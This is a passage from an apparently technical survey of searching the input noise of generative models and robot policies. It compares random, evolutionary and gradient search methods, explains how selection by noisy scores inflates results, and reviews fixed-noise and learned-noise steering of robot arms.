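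This fits the arithmetic of the cross-entropy method. With five elites, the estimated mean of each number has an error of about 0.45 in the first round, mostly from chance. Any real signal is spread over 65,536 numbers and easily lost, while the variance keeps shrinking. Searching too few numbers can also lower the score, which fell to 6.38 with 4,096 numbers and to 6.29 with 16.

EvoSearch reduces the work in a different way, by reusing partly denoised images:

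1. Evolve the starting noise, saving partly denoised images at regular points along the way.
2. At the next of these points, select saved images whose finished versions scored well.
3. Add a small amount of noise to them, matching what a stochastic sampler would add at that stage.
4. Denoise the altered copies to the end, score them and continue from a later point.

Restarting halfway through a 50-step run takes 25 steps instead of 50. But mutation by mixing is no longer suitable, because a partly denoised image isn't Gaussian. Changes made this late also mostly affect detail.

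The saving requires access to the intermediate steps, which a pure black-box search does not have. With this kind of search, the winning image depends on noise added during generation as well as on the starting vector, so there may be no single z to reuse with another prompt.

A search can also score rougher outputs. Ye and colleagues searched with Stable Diffusion XL using a four-step model instead of the usual 50-step process, then generated the final image with the full process. This cut the running time by about 85%, and SES still beat the other methods they tested under the same conditions. This shortcut works as long as ranking the noise vectors by the scores of their rough images gives nearly the same order as ranking them by the scores of the finished ones.

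### Results at equal budgets

The table gives scores from ImageReward, the model of human preferences mentioned earlier. Its scores rarely fall outside −2 to 2. Each search started afresh for every prompt, and the figures are averages over 200 prompts.

| Study and generator | Images scored per prompt | Ordinary draw | Random search | Zero-order search | Best adaptive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
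| Schweiger and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 400 | −0.16 | 1.44 | 1.50 | TRS, 1.62 |
| Schweiger and colleagues, SDXL-Lightning | 400 | 0.50 | 1.54 | 1.59 | Diagonal CMA-ES, 1.67 |
| Jajal and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 240, but 360 for CoSyNE | 0.38 | 1.41 | 1.46 | CoSyNE, 1.61 |
| Ye and colleagues, Stable Diffusion XL | 200 | −0.14 | 1.54 | 1.31 | SES, 1.62 |
| Ye and colleagues, FLUX.1-dev | 200 | 1.02 | 1.67 | 1.54 | SES, 1.79 |

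Random search achieved 84% to 95% of the best method's improvement in every row. This comparison somewhat overstates how well random search does, because scores near the top of the scale have little room to rise. Still, anyone reporting what an adaptive search elicited from a model should also report what the same number of random draws would have found.

The ranking of the adaptive methods is less certain. On SDXL-Lightning, CMA-ES led TRS by only 0.01, and no study ran all the methods side by side. Even the order of the two simplest methods varies. Zero-order search beat random search in the first three rows and lost clearly in the last two. Different step sizes or starting points could explain this, since a local search that starts from a poor vector may use its whole search budget near that vector.

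In Jajal and colleagues' comparison, CoSyNE scored 24 images in each of its 15 rounds, while the other methods scored 16. If scores follow a bell curve, the extra 120 images would have raised the random-search result by about 0.05, a quarter of CoSyNE's lead of 0.20. So CoSyNE's advantage over random search is probably real but smaller than it appears in the table.

In longer searches with another set of prompts, CoSyNE reached 1.78, compared with 1.74 for SNES and 1.66 for zero-order search. A smaller version that scored about 16 images per round reached only 1.57, but it also ran for less time than the others. The best of 2,500 random draws scored 1.37 in the same comparison, while the best of 240 scored 1.49 in another of the paper's tests. More draws from the same generator cannot lower the expected maximum, so the two tests must have differed in some other way, perhaps in their prompts.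 The 2,500-draw result is therefore weak evidence that random search scales badly.

Random search came closest to matching CoSyNE on PixArt-α, a model that generates images in a few steps, where it scored 1.67 and CoSyNE scored 1.69. On a molecule generator whose input noise consists of 291 numbers, Schweiger and colleagues measured the average distance from three target chemical properties. Random search and diagonal CMA-ES both reduced that distance from 1.21 to 0.47, and TRS reduced it to 0.39.

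Adaptive search helped more with proteins. Schweiger and colleagues scored structures by designability, a measure of whether a sequence designed for a structure is predicted to fold back into it. Ordinary draws of 100-residue proteins scored 0.02 on average. With 160 structures per search, random search reached 0.33, diagonal CMA-ES 0.44 and TRS 0.45. Random search achieved only 72% of TRS's improvement over ordinary draws, perhaps because good structures are rare and an adaptive search can use partial successes to guide its next samples.

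He et al. compared EvoSearch with random search and with particle sampling, which copies promising partly denoised images and drops the rest. They did not include other evolutionary methods. On Stable Diffusion 2.1 and FLUX.1-dev, EvoSearch scored higher than both at every compute budget they plotted. On FLUX.1-dev, it kept improving after about 10,000 network evaluations, the equivalent of generating 200 full images, while the other two methods levelled off.

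For video, He and colleagues report that EvoSearch beat random search by 32.8% with the small Wan 1.3B model and by 23.6% with HunyuanVideo. Those percentages are hard to interpret because they are based on the VideoReward score, which can be negative. Benchmark measures that the search did not optimise give a firmer comparison. EvoSearch raised their average from 46.6 to 48.7 for Wan and from 47.6 to 49.5 for HunyuanVideo. Random search raised Wan's average to 47.0 and lowered HunyuanVideo's to 45.9.

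### When gradients help

A gradient estimates how changing each noise number would affect the score, so gradient methods should need fewer images than methods that use only one score per image. But they did poorly in these tests on image models that take many steps. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the gradient method OC-Flow reached an ImageReward score of 0.42 in 335 seconds per prompt, while random search reached 1.44 in 208 seconds. Another gradient method, Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), reached 1.26 in Jajal and colleagues' longer test, in slightly more time than CoSyNE took to reach 1.78.

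Each gradient must pass back through the whole denoising process, which takes a lot of time and memory. DNO used 2.2 to 4.1 times as much graphics memory as the evolutionary methods. A gradient search also usually improves only one starting vector, so it can get stuck near a bad one. On molecules, OC-Flow reached a distance of 0.83, much worse than random search, and the share of stable molecules fell from 88% to 68%. Schweiger and colleagues suggest that the gradients for different chemical properties conflicted.

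Jajal and colleagues nevertheless expect methods with access to the model's internals to do best in long searches where only the final score matters, because CoSyNE's advantage shrinks as the number of steps grows. No gradient method has yet overtaken CoSyNE in their figures.

Weissl and colleagues' tests of image classifiers show the clearest gain in efficiency. For everyday objects, HyNeA, which uses gradients, needed about 17 to 25 generated images per test case, while GIFTbench needed 282 to 700. HyNeA also took only a third to a half of the time. But it trains an extra network attached to the frozen generator instead of choosing the generator's noise, so its success is weaker evidence of what the generator could already do.

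Gradients also take much less computation for generators that work in a single step. Harrington and colleagues relied on gradients to adjust the noise for SDXL-Turbo, as did Ota and colleagues to refine it for MotionLCM.

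## Scoring a noise vector by a family of its outputs

If a generator is deterministic, a noise vector needs only one score per prompt, because a second run gives the same output. If some randomness r remains, the same vector gives a different output each time. A single score then depends on both the vector and r, so a search that keeps the best single score tends to keep vectors that happened to get a favorable r.

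The outputs that one vector gives as r varies are its family. A search can generate m members of the family and average their scores:

F(z) = [S(G(z, c, r₁)) + … + S(G(z, c, rₘ))] / m

S is the scorer, and each rᵢ is a separate random draw. When every output either succeeds or fails, F(z) is the share of successes, which estimates the vector's true success rate p(z, c). "Family-level score" describes this average but is not an established term. Patil and colleagues average the reward over M attempts. *A Reexamination of Noise-Driven Robustness Evolution in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2026) applies the same operation to simulated gene networks. It runs several random trials of each network, ranks the networks by mean fitness and keeps the top fraction as parents.

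The draws should vary as they will in use. For a robot, r may include the cube's position and some sampler noise, and the attempts are more informative if each one uses a new position. Suppose the position adds a variance of 0.10 to a single score and the sampler adds 0.13. The average of 20 attempts from 20 positions has a variance of 0.23/20 = 0.0115. With only four positions, the variance is 0.10/4 + 0.13/20 = 0.0315, nearly three times as much. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) similarly recommends adding new tasks before repeating old ones when testing AI agents.

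### Averaging over neighbours instead

Averaging over r is different from averaging over altered copies of z. The search methods SNES and PGPE, which Jajal and colleagues tested, do the latter. They raise the average score over a distribution of vectors, which favours flat regions, where nearby vectors score about equally well.

Suppose an output of the earlier deterministic generator, x = 10 + 2z, counts as a success if it lies between 12.9 and 13.1. The vector z = 1.5 succeeds every time, so its family-level score is 1. But if a search adds Gaussian changes with a standard deviation of 0.2 to z, only 20% of the altered copies succeed. Scoring by that percentage would rank z = 1.5 below a vector in a broad region where 60% of outputs succeed, even though z = 1.5 is the better vector to save and reuse.

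Neighbours can still help estimate a vector's own score if nearby vectors have similar scores. In *Taking the GP Out of the Loop*, Bafna, Jadhav and Sweet (2025) estimate each candidate's value from its ten nearest neighbours, giving distant ones less weight. This requires no extra evaluations. But they warn that distance separates points less well as the number of dimensions grows. The largest of their five main test problems had 180 dimensions, while the noise of an image model has thousands.

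### How selection rewards luck

Suppose a search tries 100 noise vectors that all have a true success rate of 40%. If each vector is scored on five draws, its chance of succeeding on all five is 0.4⁵, or 1.02%. The chance that at least one of the 100 does so is 1 − (1 − 0.0102)¹⁰⁰, or 64%. With 20 draws each, the chance that at least one scores 80% or more is only about 3%.

Smaller errors take many more draws to remove. If all 100 vectors have the same true score of 40%, the best measured score among them averages 93% with five draws per vector, 68% with 20 and 52% with 100. Even with 100 draws, the best score is 12 points too high.

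Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for its size when scores follow a bell curve. The best of K candidates has a measured score that is too high, on average, by

(1 − ρ) σ κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, ρ is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of K standard Gaussian draws. In the example with 20 draws, ρ = 0, σ = 0.11 and κ = 2.5. The formula gives an error of 27 points, and the exact calculation gives 28.

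Hu and Tang tested the formula on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model proposed four new versions. The program scored them on a fixed set of questions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. With 16 questions, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on 600 others. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In a separate analysis with 16 questions, the winner's real advantage over the average candidate was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage. The same arithmetic applies to noise vectors and anything else that a search selects by a noisy score.

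*Feedback Over Form* (2026) reports the same effect in an evolutionary search over code-writing systems built from small language models. The search ran each system once, and averaging five runs lowered the scores by 5–7%. The system that did best on retesting did not come from the search run with the highest score.

Luck can also make one search method look better than another. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, searched for reward functions that help an agent to learn two small grid-world tasks. CMA-ES and random search each tried 120 candidates, with three random seeds per task. Metoyer then rescored the top three from each method with ten new seeds per task:

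| Method | Scores during the search | Scores with new seeds |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.71, 0.69, 0.68 | 0.59, 0.60, 0.50 |
| Random search | 0.61, 0.58, 0.51 | 0.63, 0.63, 0.62 |

CMA-ES had led by 0.10 but now trailed slightly. Metoyer thinks the fall fits a winner's curse. Selection cannot explain why all three random-search candidates rose, since it should have inflated their first scores too. With so few seeds, the rise may be due to chance.

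### How many draws a vector needs

How far a score can be trusted depends on how much the vectors really differ. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses a standard formula for the reliability of an average:

ρₘ = between / (between + within/m)

"Between" is the variance of the true success rates across vectors, and "within" is the variance of single scores for one vector. A reliability of 1 means that all the variation in measured scores comes from true differences between vectors, and 0 means that it all comes from chance.

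Suppose the true rates have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The between-vector variance is 0.1² = 0.01. A single success or failure has a total variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, which leaves 0.23 for the within-vector part. The reliability is then:

- 0.01/(0.01 + 0.23/5) = 0.18 for five draws
- 0.01/(0.01 + 0.23/20) = 0.47 for 20 draws
- 0.01/(0.01 + 0.23/100) = 0.81 for 100 draws

Reliability also determines how much to discount a high score. The best estimate of a vector's true rate is roughly 0.4 + ρₘ(F − 0.4), where F is the measured score. A perfect score from five draws therefore gives an estimate of only 51%, while a lower score of 16 successes in 20 draws gives 59%. Hu and Tang applied a similar correction to their winners. With 16 questions, it reduced the average error from 5.0 points to 0.6.

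*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* sets 0.8 as the usual threshold for reliability, and reaching it takes 92 draws in this example. Only 12 draws would be needed if the standard deviation between vectors were 0.25 instead of 0.1. The cube-picking policy may be closer to that case, since the 400 vectors that Patil and colleagues compared had success rates from about 5% to nearly 100%. Five attempts can eliminate a vector that almost always fails, but they can't rank two good ones, because a vector with a true success rate of 80% gets five out of five about a third of the time.

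On a fixed budget, more draws per vector leave fewer vectors to try. Patil and colleagues note that trying more vectors gives better coverage but raises the risk that the selected vector will do worse in new conditions. The table shows the trade-off for random search with a budget of 2,000 outputs, assuming true rates are spread as above.

| Draws per vector | Vectors tried | Winner's average score in the search | Winner's average true success rate |
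|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 | 100% | 51% |
| 20 | 100 | 77% | 57% |
| 50 | 40 | 67% | 58% |
| 100 | 20 | 61% | 57% |

Searches with 20 to 100 draws find about equally good vectors, but the search score overstates the quality of the winning vector by 20 points with 20 draws and by 4 points with 100.

Reliability also falls during an adaptive search because the candidates become more alike. The variance between vectors shrinks while the variance from luck stays the same, so a number of draws that was enough in the first round may be far too few by the tenth. This may have contributed to Metoyer's result, because the three CMA-ES finalists came from the tenth and twelfth of 12 rounds.

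### When the noise does not carry the ability

If the between-vector variance is zero, the reliability is zero for any number of draws. Every vector then has the base success rate, so a generator that succeeds in 40% of attempts overall will succeed at that same rate for any choice of z. The stochastic sampler described earlier comes close to this case because its output hardly depends on the starting noise.

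Measured scores can vary widely even when all the vectors are equally good. With five draws per vector, the scores of 100 equally good vectors have a variance of about 0.24/5 = 0.048. If the vectors' true rates have a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance rises only to 0.056. A variance estimated from 100 vectors is uncertain by about 13%, so the difference could easily go unnoticed in one search. With 20 draws per vector, the two variances are 0.012 and 0.0215, which are easy to tell apart.

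Anyone can run this check before a search by scoring several draws from each of a sample of ordinary noise vectors. Subtracting the within-vector variance divided by m, the number of draws per vector, from the variance of the vectors' average scores gives an estimate of how much their true means vary. If the estimate is close to zero, the search is unlikely to beat the base rate, unless good vectors are too rare for the sample to include one.

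### Mean, lower bound, quantile and maximum

The mean is only one way to summarise a family, and different summaries support different claims.

| Summary | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Mean | The vector succeeds this often, or scores this much on average |
| Lower confidence bound | The vector succeeds at least this often, allowing for the small number of draws |
| Low quantile, such as the 10th percentile | Nine in ten of the vector's outputs are at least this good |
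| Maximum | The vector has produced an output this good at least once |

Scoring vectors by a lower confidence bound on their success rate penalises those with few draws. Patil and colleagues use the Wilson interval for the share of tasks on which their method helped, and the same formula works for the success rate of one vector. At the 95% level, five successes in five draws give a lower bound of 57%, and 18 in 20 give 70%. The bound therefore ranks the second vector higher, even though its mean success rate is lower.

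However, the Wilson bound assumes that someone chose the vector before seeing its score. In the example with 100 equally good vectors, a vector with five out of five has a lower bound of 57%, although its true rate is 40%. One correction is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of vectors tried. With an exact binomial interval, this lowers the bound to 19%, which is valid but loose because it is based on only five draws.

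A low quantile is a suitable score when a bad output would do serious harm. If one vector always scores 0.6 and another scores 1 on 60% of draws and 0 on the rest, their means are equal, but their 10th percentiles are 0.6 and 0. Estimating a low quantile takes more draws than estimating a mean, because with ten draws the 10th percentile depends almost entirely on the worst one or two. Low quantiles add little when outputs only pass or fail. When failed outputs score zero and successful ones get a graded score, reporting the success rate and the average score of the successes separately can be clearer. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* splits scores this way.

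The maximum rises with the number of draws. A vector with a true success rate of 10% has a 41% chance of at least one success in five draws and an 88% chance in 20. Ranking by the maximum also favours families whose scores vary more. The best of 20 draws averages 0.87 for a family with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, but only 0.69 for a family with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The maximum is good evidence that the generator can produce an output at all, but to get that output again, the user has to save the random draw r as well as the noise vector.

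None of these summaries measures variety. A vector that gives the same valid molecule every time has a perfect success rate but is of little use to a chemist who wants many candidates. *Evolutionary One-Step Generators* (Vukojevic, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) counts the distinct successes instead. If output u has probability p(u), the expected number in N draws is the sum of 1 − (1 − p(u))ᴺ over all successful outputs. A vector that produces 50 different valid molecules, each with a probability of 1%, succeeds in only half its draws, but 20 draws give about nine different valid molecules on average, compared with one from the perfectly reliable vector.

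### Cheaper ways to reduce luck

The most direct way to reduce luck is to use a deterministic sampler. An image or protein generator with an ODE sampler and a fixed prompt gives each vector one exact score. For language models, *Feedback Over Form* recommends switching off random word choice during the search or averaging three to five runs. A vector chosen with a deterministic sampler needs another test if users will run the generator with a stochastic one. A deterministic sampler also doesn't remove randomness from outside the generator, such as the position of a cube.

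A search can also control the extra noise. *Diffusion Crossover* (2026) uses the stochastic sampler DDPM and combines images by interpolating their whole sequences of noise. The search then chooses everything that was random, which makes results repeatable. However, the search space is larger, and a single starting vector no longer accounts for the result.

#### Shared random draws

If every vector faces the same r₁ to rₘ, none of them can win just by meeting easier conditions. The variance of the difference between two vectors' average scores is

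2 × within × (1 − correlation) / m

The correlation measures how much the same draws help or hurt both vectors. If it is 0.5, sharing the draws works as well as doubling their number. Vukojevic and colleagues share draws to compare slightly different versions of a network while training it. They point out that with separate random draws, even two identical networks would give different outputs.

Bafna and colleagues compared the two approaches on five noisy problems, including landing a simulated spacecraft and making a one-legged robot hop. With "frozen noise", they ran every candidate on the same set of random seeds and averaged its scores. With "natural noise", each run used a new seed. They found natural noise harder for all the search methods. But they tested the natural-noise winners on separate seeds, while the scores they reported for the frozen-noise winners came from the seeds used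 in the search. Part of the apparent advantage of frozen noise could therefore be selection bias.

That bias is the main weakness of shared draws. They make comparisons between vectors fairer, but a search can find a vector that happens to suit five particular cube positions. Hu and Tang's loops reused the same questions throughout, and the inflated scores built up over the first few rounds. As a compromise, Metoyer's design uses the same seeds for all candidates in a round and new seeds in the next. A search that does this should also rescore any old winner it keeps, because a vector that was lucky in an early round can otherwise stay ahead of better ones.

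#### Racing and rescoring

Racing gives more draws to the vectors that still look promising. In sequential halving, every vector gets a few draws, the worse half drops out, and the rest get a few more. With 64 vectors at the start and five draws per remaining vector in each round, six rounds take 630 draws and leave one winner, which has received 30. Giving all 64 vectors 30 draws each would take 1,920.

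Patil and colleagues divide their starting states into separate sets, one for each round, so surviving vectors are always tested on new states. In their experiments, sequential halving made the cross-entropy method more sample-efficient but slower, because each round could start only after the previous one finished. On one task, the running time rose from 23 to 67 minutes for the same number of simulated steps.

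The first cut is the riskiest because it relies on the fewest draws. If true rates have a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a vector with a true rate of 60% is in about the top 3%. After five draws, it has about a one-in-five chance of ranking in the worse half. Using more draws in the first round, or dropping fewer vectors, lowers this risk but saves fewer draws overall.

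A simpler version scores every vector using little compute, then rescores only the highest-scoring ones. *POLCA* uses a language model to improve prompts and programs. It keeps a ranked list of candidates and retests the most promising so that random variation in their scores averages out. It found better solutions faster than existing methods on four kinds of problem. However, it also discards near-duplicates and summarises past attempts, so retesting may account for only part of the improvement.

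### More generations or more repeats

These calculations don't account for how repeated draws reduce the number of updates the budget allows. An adaptive search needs many updates to improve its candidates. Wang and Lu (2026) argue in *Depth over Fidelity in Fixed-Budget Noisy Evolution Strategies* that when scores are very noisy, it is often better to score each candidate about once and run more generations.

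If a search has B evaluations in total and scores each of λ candidates k times per generation, it completes about B/(kλ) generations. In one of Wang and Lu's settings, B was 8,000 and λ was 15. That allows 533 generations with one evaluation per candidate, 106 with five and 53 with ten.

The repeats also become less effective as the search proceeds. The number needed to rank two candidates correctly grows with the inverse square of the difference between their true scores, so halving the difference takes four times as many repeats. The most important comparisons are between candidates just above and just below the selection cut-off. Their scores usually differ only slightly, and the differences shrink further as the candidates become more alike.

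Wang and Lu's method, RB-PEM, uses the uncertainty instead of trying to remove it. In each generation of CMA-ES, it works as follows:

1. Score every candidate once, and score at most one of them again.
2. Use the differences between repeated scores, collected over many generations, to estimate how much luck affects a score.
3. Simulate 32 alternative rankings by adding random luck of that size to estimates of the candidates' true scores.
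4. Weight each candidate by its average influence over these rankings. In the simplest version, a candidate that makes the top group in half of them counts for half as much as one that always does.

On average, this moves the search in the same direction as a single noisy ranking would, but with less random variation. The smoothing is unnecessary when rankings are stable, so a second version, probe-and-switch, scores one set of candidates twice at the start. It uses RB-PEM if the two rankings differ a lot and ordinary CMA-ES if they agree.

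Wang and Lu tested the methods on 30 noisy mathematical functions with 10, 20 or 40 variables, using 15 versions of each. They added six practical problems, including balancing a pole and tuning classifiers, with 50 runs each. They judged most results by the noise-free value of the final solution. The table shows how often probe-and-switch beat each alternative.

| Alternative | Share of comparisons that probe-and-switch won |
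|---|---|
| CMA-ES with ten evaluations per candidate | 85.6% |
| CMA-ES with five evaluations per candidate | 79.3% |
| CMA-ES that decides during the run how much to re-evaluate | 77.4% |
| CMA-ES with one evaluation per candidate | 54.3% |

Ordinary CMA-ES with one evaluation came close to probe-and-switch, so most of probe-and-switch's advantage over the repeated-evaluation methods seems to come from running more generations. The weighting adds a smaller, inconsistent gain. On a digit-recognition task, ordinary CMA-ES won 33 of 50 runs.

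Some of the functions were extremely noisy. Wang and Lu measured the disagreement between two rankings of the same candidates on a scale where unrelated rankings average about 0.33. Half of the 30 functions scored between 0.30 and 0.35, so a single ranking gave the search almost no information. CMA-ES could still make progress because each update averages over several candidates, and independent random errors cancel out over hundreds of small updates.

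Hu and Tang's results suggest the same for searches over instructions. Over whole runs, stricter rules for accepting a new instruction did not beat keeping the best-scoring one. Larger question sets led to bigger real gains on a question-classification task, but not on school mathematics problems.

None of these experiments searched a generator's input noise. The cube-picking policy's 32 numbers are within the range that Wang and Lu tested, but the thousands in an image model are far outside it. Their result also depends on updates that average over many candidates. Random search has no later generations in which luck can cancel out, so it still needs repeats, and the table for 2,000 outputs shows what it loses with only five. The cross-entropy method updates a distribution, but the version that Patil and colleagues use returns the vector with the highest average score from any round. The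 updates may work well with noisy scores, but that final choice is as exposed to luck as random search.

### Fresh draws for the final claim

Wang and Lu could look up a solution's true value in their benchmark functions, but the only way to learn a noise vector's true success rate is to generate more outputs. Estimating the rate from the outputs used to choose the vector will overstate it, so the final estimate needs new outputs, regardless of how the search allocated the earlier ones.

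A fair final test runs one noise vector, fixed in advance, on random draws and starting conditions that the search did not use. Ordinary noise should be tested under the same conditions, which gives a base success rate and removes some of the effect of luck on the difference. Hu and Tang recommend this kind of test for self-improvement loops. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

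A test with more draws can detect smaller differences. Suppose the chosen vector has a true rate of 57% and ordinary noise has 40%. With 100 separate draws for each, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so the 17-point gap would usually be clear. With 20 draws each, the standard error is about 16 points, and a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

Using new draws to choose between finalists biases the winner's score on those draws upward. If ten vectors all have a true rate of 40% and each gets 50 new draws, the best of them will score about 51% on average. Metoyer recognised this problem, called the scores with new seeds selection scores too, and tested the final winners on another 20 seeds. The same bias can affect held-out robot results, such as those of Patil and colleagues, who report the best held-out success rate in each search run for one benchmark. They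 used 300 attempts per vector, which keeps the bias small. If ten vectors all had a true rate of 70%, the best would score about 4 points too high. Running another set of attempts for the winning vector alone would remove that bias.

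## Robot policies steered by one fixed noise vector

A robot policy normally draws fresh noise for each planned movement. Patil and colleagues used one constant vector instead. They call the vector a golden ticket if the policy performs better with it than with fresh noise on attempts that the search did not use.

### The experiments

The first version of the study covered 43 tasks and used random search, keeping the vector with the highest average return over a set of starting states.

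| Tasks | Frozen policy | Vectors tried | Search attempts per vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a simulated cube | Small flow-matching network that reads positions | About 250 for each of four networks | 25 |
| Four robomimic tasks | Published diffusion policies that read positions | 5,000 per task | 100 |
| 30 LIBERO tasks | SmolVLA, a vision-language-action model | 1,081 to 1,416 per group of ten tasks | 3 to 5 |
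| Five two-armed DexMimicGen tasks | Diffusion policies that read camera images | 500 per task | 50 |
| Three tasks on a real arm | Diffusion policies that read camera images or 3D points | 6 or 10 per task | 5 or 25 |

The current version covers 51 tasks and adds the cross-entropy method. According to the project page, fixed vectors beat ordinary noise on 46 of the tasks. On Can, a robomimic task in which an arm moves a drinks can, the success rate rose from 42.8% to 95.0%. The earlier search, which tested 5,000 random vectors over half a million simulated attempts, had reached only 80.8% from the same 42.8%.

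In three of the five exceptions in the first version, the policy already succeeded in all 50 test attempts with ordinary noise. The other two exceptions were Square, in which an arm fits a square nut over a peg, and Threading, where the policy succeeded in 60% of attempts with the best vector and 62% with ordinary noise.

The trade-off between tasks described earlier for LIBERO-Goal appeared in all three LIBERO groups. No single vector beat ordinary noise on average across the ten tasks in any group, and the best vectors trailed it by 2.6 points in two groups and by 12 in the third. Patil and colleagues suggest that different tasks need different motions, such as grasping from above or from the side.

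The variety among vectors is useful when a user cares about more than success. Among 400 vectors for picking up the simulated cube, the average length of a successful attempt ranged from about 180 to 220 steps. A user could keep a fast vector and a more reliable one and switch between them without designing a new reward or running another search.

### How the reported vectors were chosen

The largest gain came on a simulated task where the policy succeeded in 21% of attempts with ordinary noise and 100% with the chosen vector. That vector came from a large search, while repeated smaller searches on the same task reached 69.3%. None of the three searches for this task in the paper's comparison of search methods found the 100% vector. The largest of the three tried 270 candidates and reached 67.7%.

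An excellent vector exists for this policy, as the 100% result shows, but 69.3% is a better guide to what someone with a modest search budget would find. The selection bias in the comparison's held-out rates is small, as explained earlier.

Selection could inflate the LIBERO results in the first version much more. With three to five attempts per vector and more than 1,000 vectors in each group, many vectors could tie for the best score, so the search scores alone could hardly identify a single best vector. If the 50 test attempts helped break the ties, the reported rates are too high. The best of 30 vectors that each have a true success rate of 80% would score about 91% on a 50-attempt test. The average gains in the three groups were 8 to 13 points, so selection could account for a large part of them. It could not explain the biggest differences on single tasks, such as a rise from 62% to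 100%.

### Why a larger noise space can be easier to search

Patil and colleagues found that 2.5% of random noise vectors beat the base policy in a 28-dimensional noise space, and more than half did in a 1,600-dimensional one. For a 95% chance of drawing at least one vector that beats the base policy, a searcher would need 119 random draws in the first space and at most five in the second.

Random search depends on the share of ordinary draws that are good, and the length of the vector doesn't determine that share. Lee and colleagues found that a policy's push follows the average of the noise over time, which helps explain why. A policy such as SmolVLA takes 1,600 noise numbers, 32 for each of 50 steps, so there are only 32 averages, and a single arm with a gripper uses about seven of them. A vector of 28 numbers, with seven for each of four steps, also has seven averages. For smooth movements,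 the two spaces may therefore offer about the same number of influential choices.

The share of noise vectors that help then depends more on what the task requires. Suppose a policy fails mainly because it reaches slightly too high. Half of all noise vectors average below zero in the vertical coordinate, so about half would help. If a task needs the average to have the right sign in five coordinates at once, only 1 in 32 vectors, or 3%, would help. This account is simplified, and the policy's original success rate also matters, since a policy that already succeeds in 95% of attempts is harder to improve on than one that succeeds in 40%.

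### Results on a real arm

The real-robot searches were small, so the table below lists them in full. The counts come from the first version of the study, and the percentages in the third column are averages over all the vectors tried.

| Task | Ordinary noise | All fixed vectors during the search | Chosen vector on new attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a cube | 40 of 50 | 81 of 150 (54%) | 49 of 50 |
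| Pushing a cup to a mark | 4 of 10 | 27 of 50 (54%) | 10 of 10 |
| Picking up a banana, searched location | 3 of 10 | 7 of 50 (14%) | 5 of 5 |
| Picking up a banana, four other locations | 22 of 40 | Not searched | 22 of 40 |

The cube result is the most convincing. Its 18-point gain is three times its standard error, and the researchers tested the chosen vector on 50 attempts after the search ended.

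The cup vector was tested in only ten attempts. It succeeded in all ten, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 72% to 100%, compared with 17% to 69% for ordinary noise. The vector is probably better than ordinary noise, but the true gain could be far from the reported 60 points. Five of the ten vectors in the search succeeded every time, which makes it less likely that the chosen vector's result was due to luck alone.

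The banana result is weaker than the paper's text suggests. The text reports an average success rate across the table of 50% with ordinary noise and 68% with the chosen vector, but the counts in the appendix give 64% for the vector. The overall improvement comes entirely from the location where the search took place. Across the other locations, the vector and ordinary noise had the same total number of successes, although results at individual locations differed greatly. The vector raised successes from 1 in 10 to 10 in 10 at one location and cut them from 5 to 0 at another. Patil and colleagues note that the vector did worse at the two rightmost locations, and suggest that covering the whole table may take several vectors.

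The project page summary gives a real-robot improvement of up to 28 points within 60 search attempts, which is smaller than the improvement in the cup result.

One of the six vectors in the cube search succeeded only once in 25 attempts. When the researchers tested it again, the robot missed the cube in 48 of 50 attempts. (A table in the paper's first version records 2 successes in 48 attempts, also about 4%.) The same frozen policy succeeds 98%, 80% or 4% of the time, depending on how its noise is set. Anyone who controls the noise could make the robot fail almost every time without changing the policy's weights. An evaluator who fixed one random seed to make a test repeatable could also badly misjudge how well the policy normally performs.

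The gain came from choosing the vector, not from holding the noise constant. Across the six vectors, the arm picked up the cube in 54% of attempts, compared with 80% with fresh noise.

### Noise that responds to what the robot sees

A constant vector cannot correct errors that point in different directions in different places. If a policy stops a centimetre short on the left side of the table and goes a centimetre too far on the right, a push that fixes one side makes the other worse. Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, had already developed a method that avoids this problem. Their method, DSRL, trains a small network to choose new noise for each observation:

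1. The network, called the actor, reads the observation and picks a noise vector.
2. The frozen policy turns the vector into a planned movement, and the robot carries it out.
3. A second network, the critic, learns from the rewards to predict how well the attempt will go with a given observation and noise vector.
4. Training shifts the actor towards vectors that the critic rates highly.

Many noise vectors lead to almost the same movement, and one version of DSRL uses this. It first trains a critic on movements, then trains a second critic to estimate the value of each noise vector from the movement it produces. One trial then provides information about noise vectors the robot has never tried. On Square, this version needed about half as many samples as the simpler one.

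DSRL reached near-optimal performance on all four robomimic tasks, including Square, where the search for a constant vector found no improvement. This is the clearest sign that adapting the noise to the observation can matter. The comparison isn't controlled, though, because Wagenmaker and colleagues trained their own, somewhat stronger base policy for Square.

The method also improved policies on real robots. One policy's success at putting a cube in a bowl rose from 2 in 10 tests to 9 in 10 after about 40 training attempts. With π₀, a general-purpose robot policy with 3.3 billion parameters, success at switching on a toaster rose from 5 in 20 to 18 in 20 after 80 attempts, and success at putting a spoon on a plate rose from 15 in 20 to 19 in 20 after 65. The searches for a constant vector used a similar number of attempts, between 50 and 150.

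DSRL takes more work than searching for a constant vector, mainly in design and tuning. It needs an actor, at least one critic, and settings such as network size, the number of updates per step and the largest noise value the actor may choose. Hidden layers in the published experiments ranged from 128 to 2,048 units. A search for a constant vector requires choosing little more than how many candidates to try and how many attempts to give each, and the robot needs no extra network afterwards. DSRL still needs much less memory than retraining. The actor for π₀ was trained on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory, while fine-tuning the whole model takes about 70 GB.

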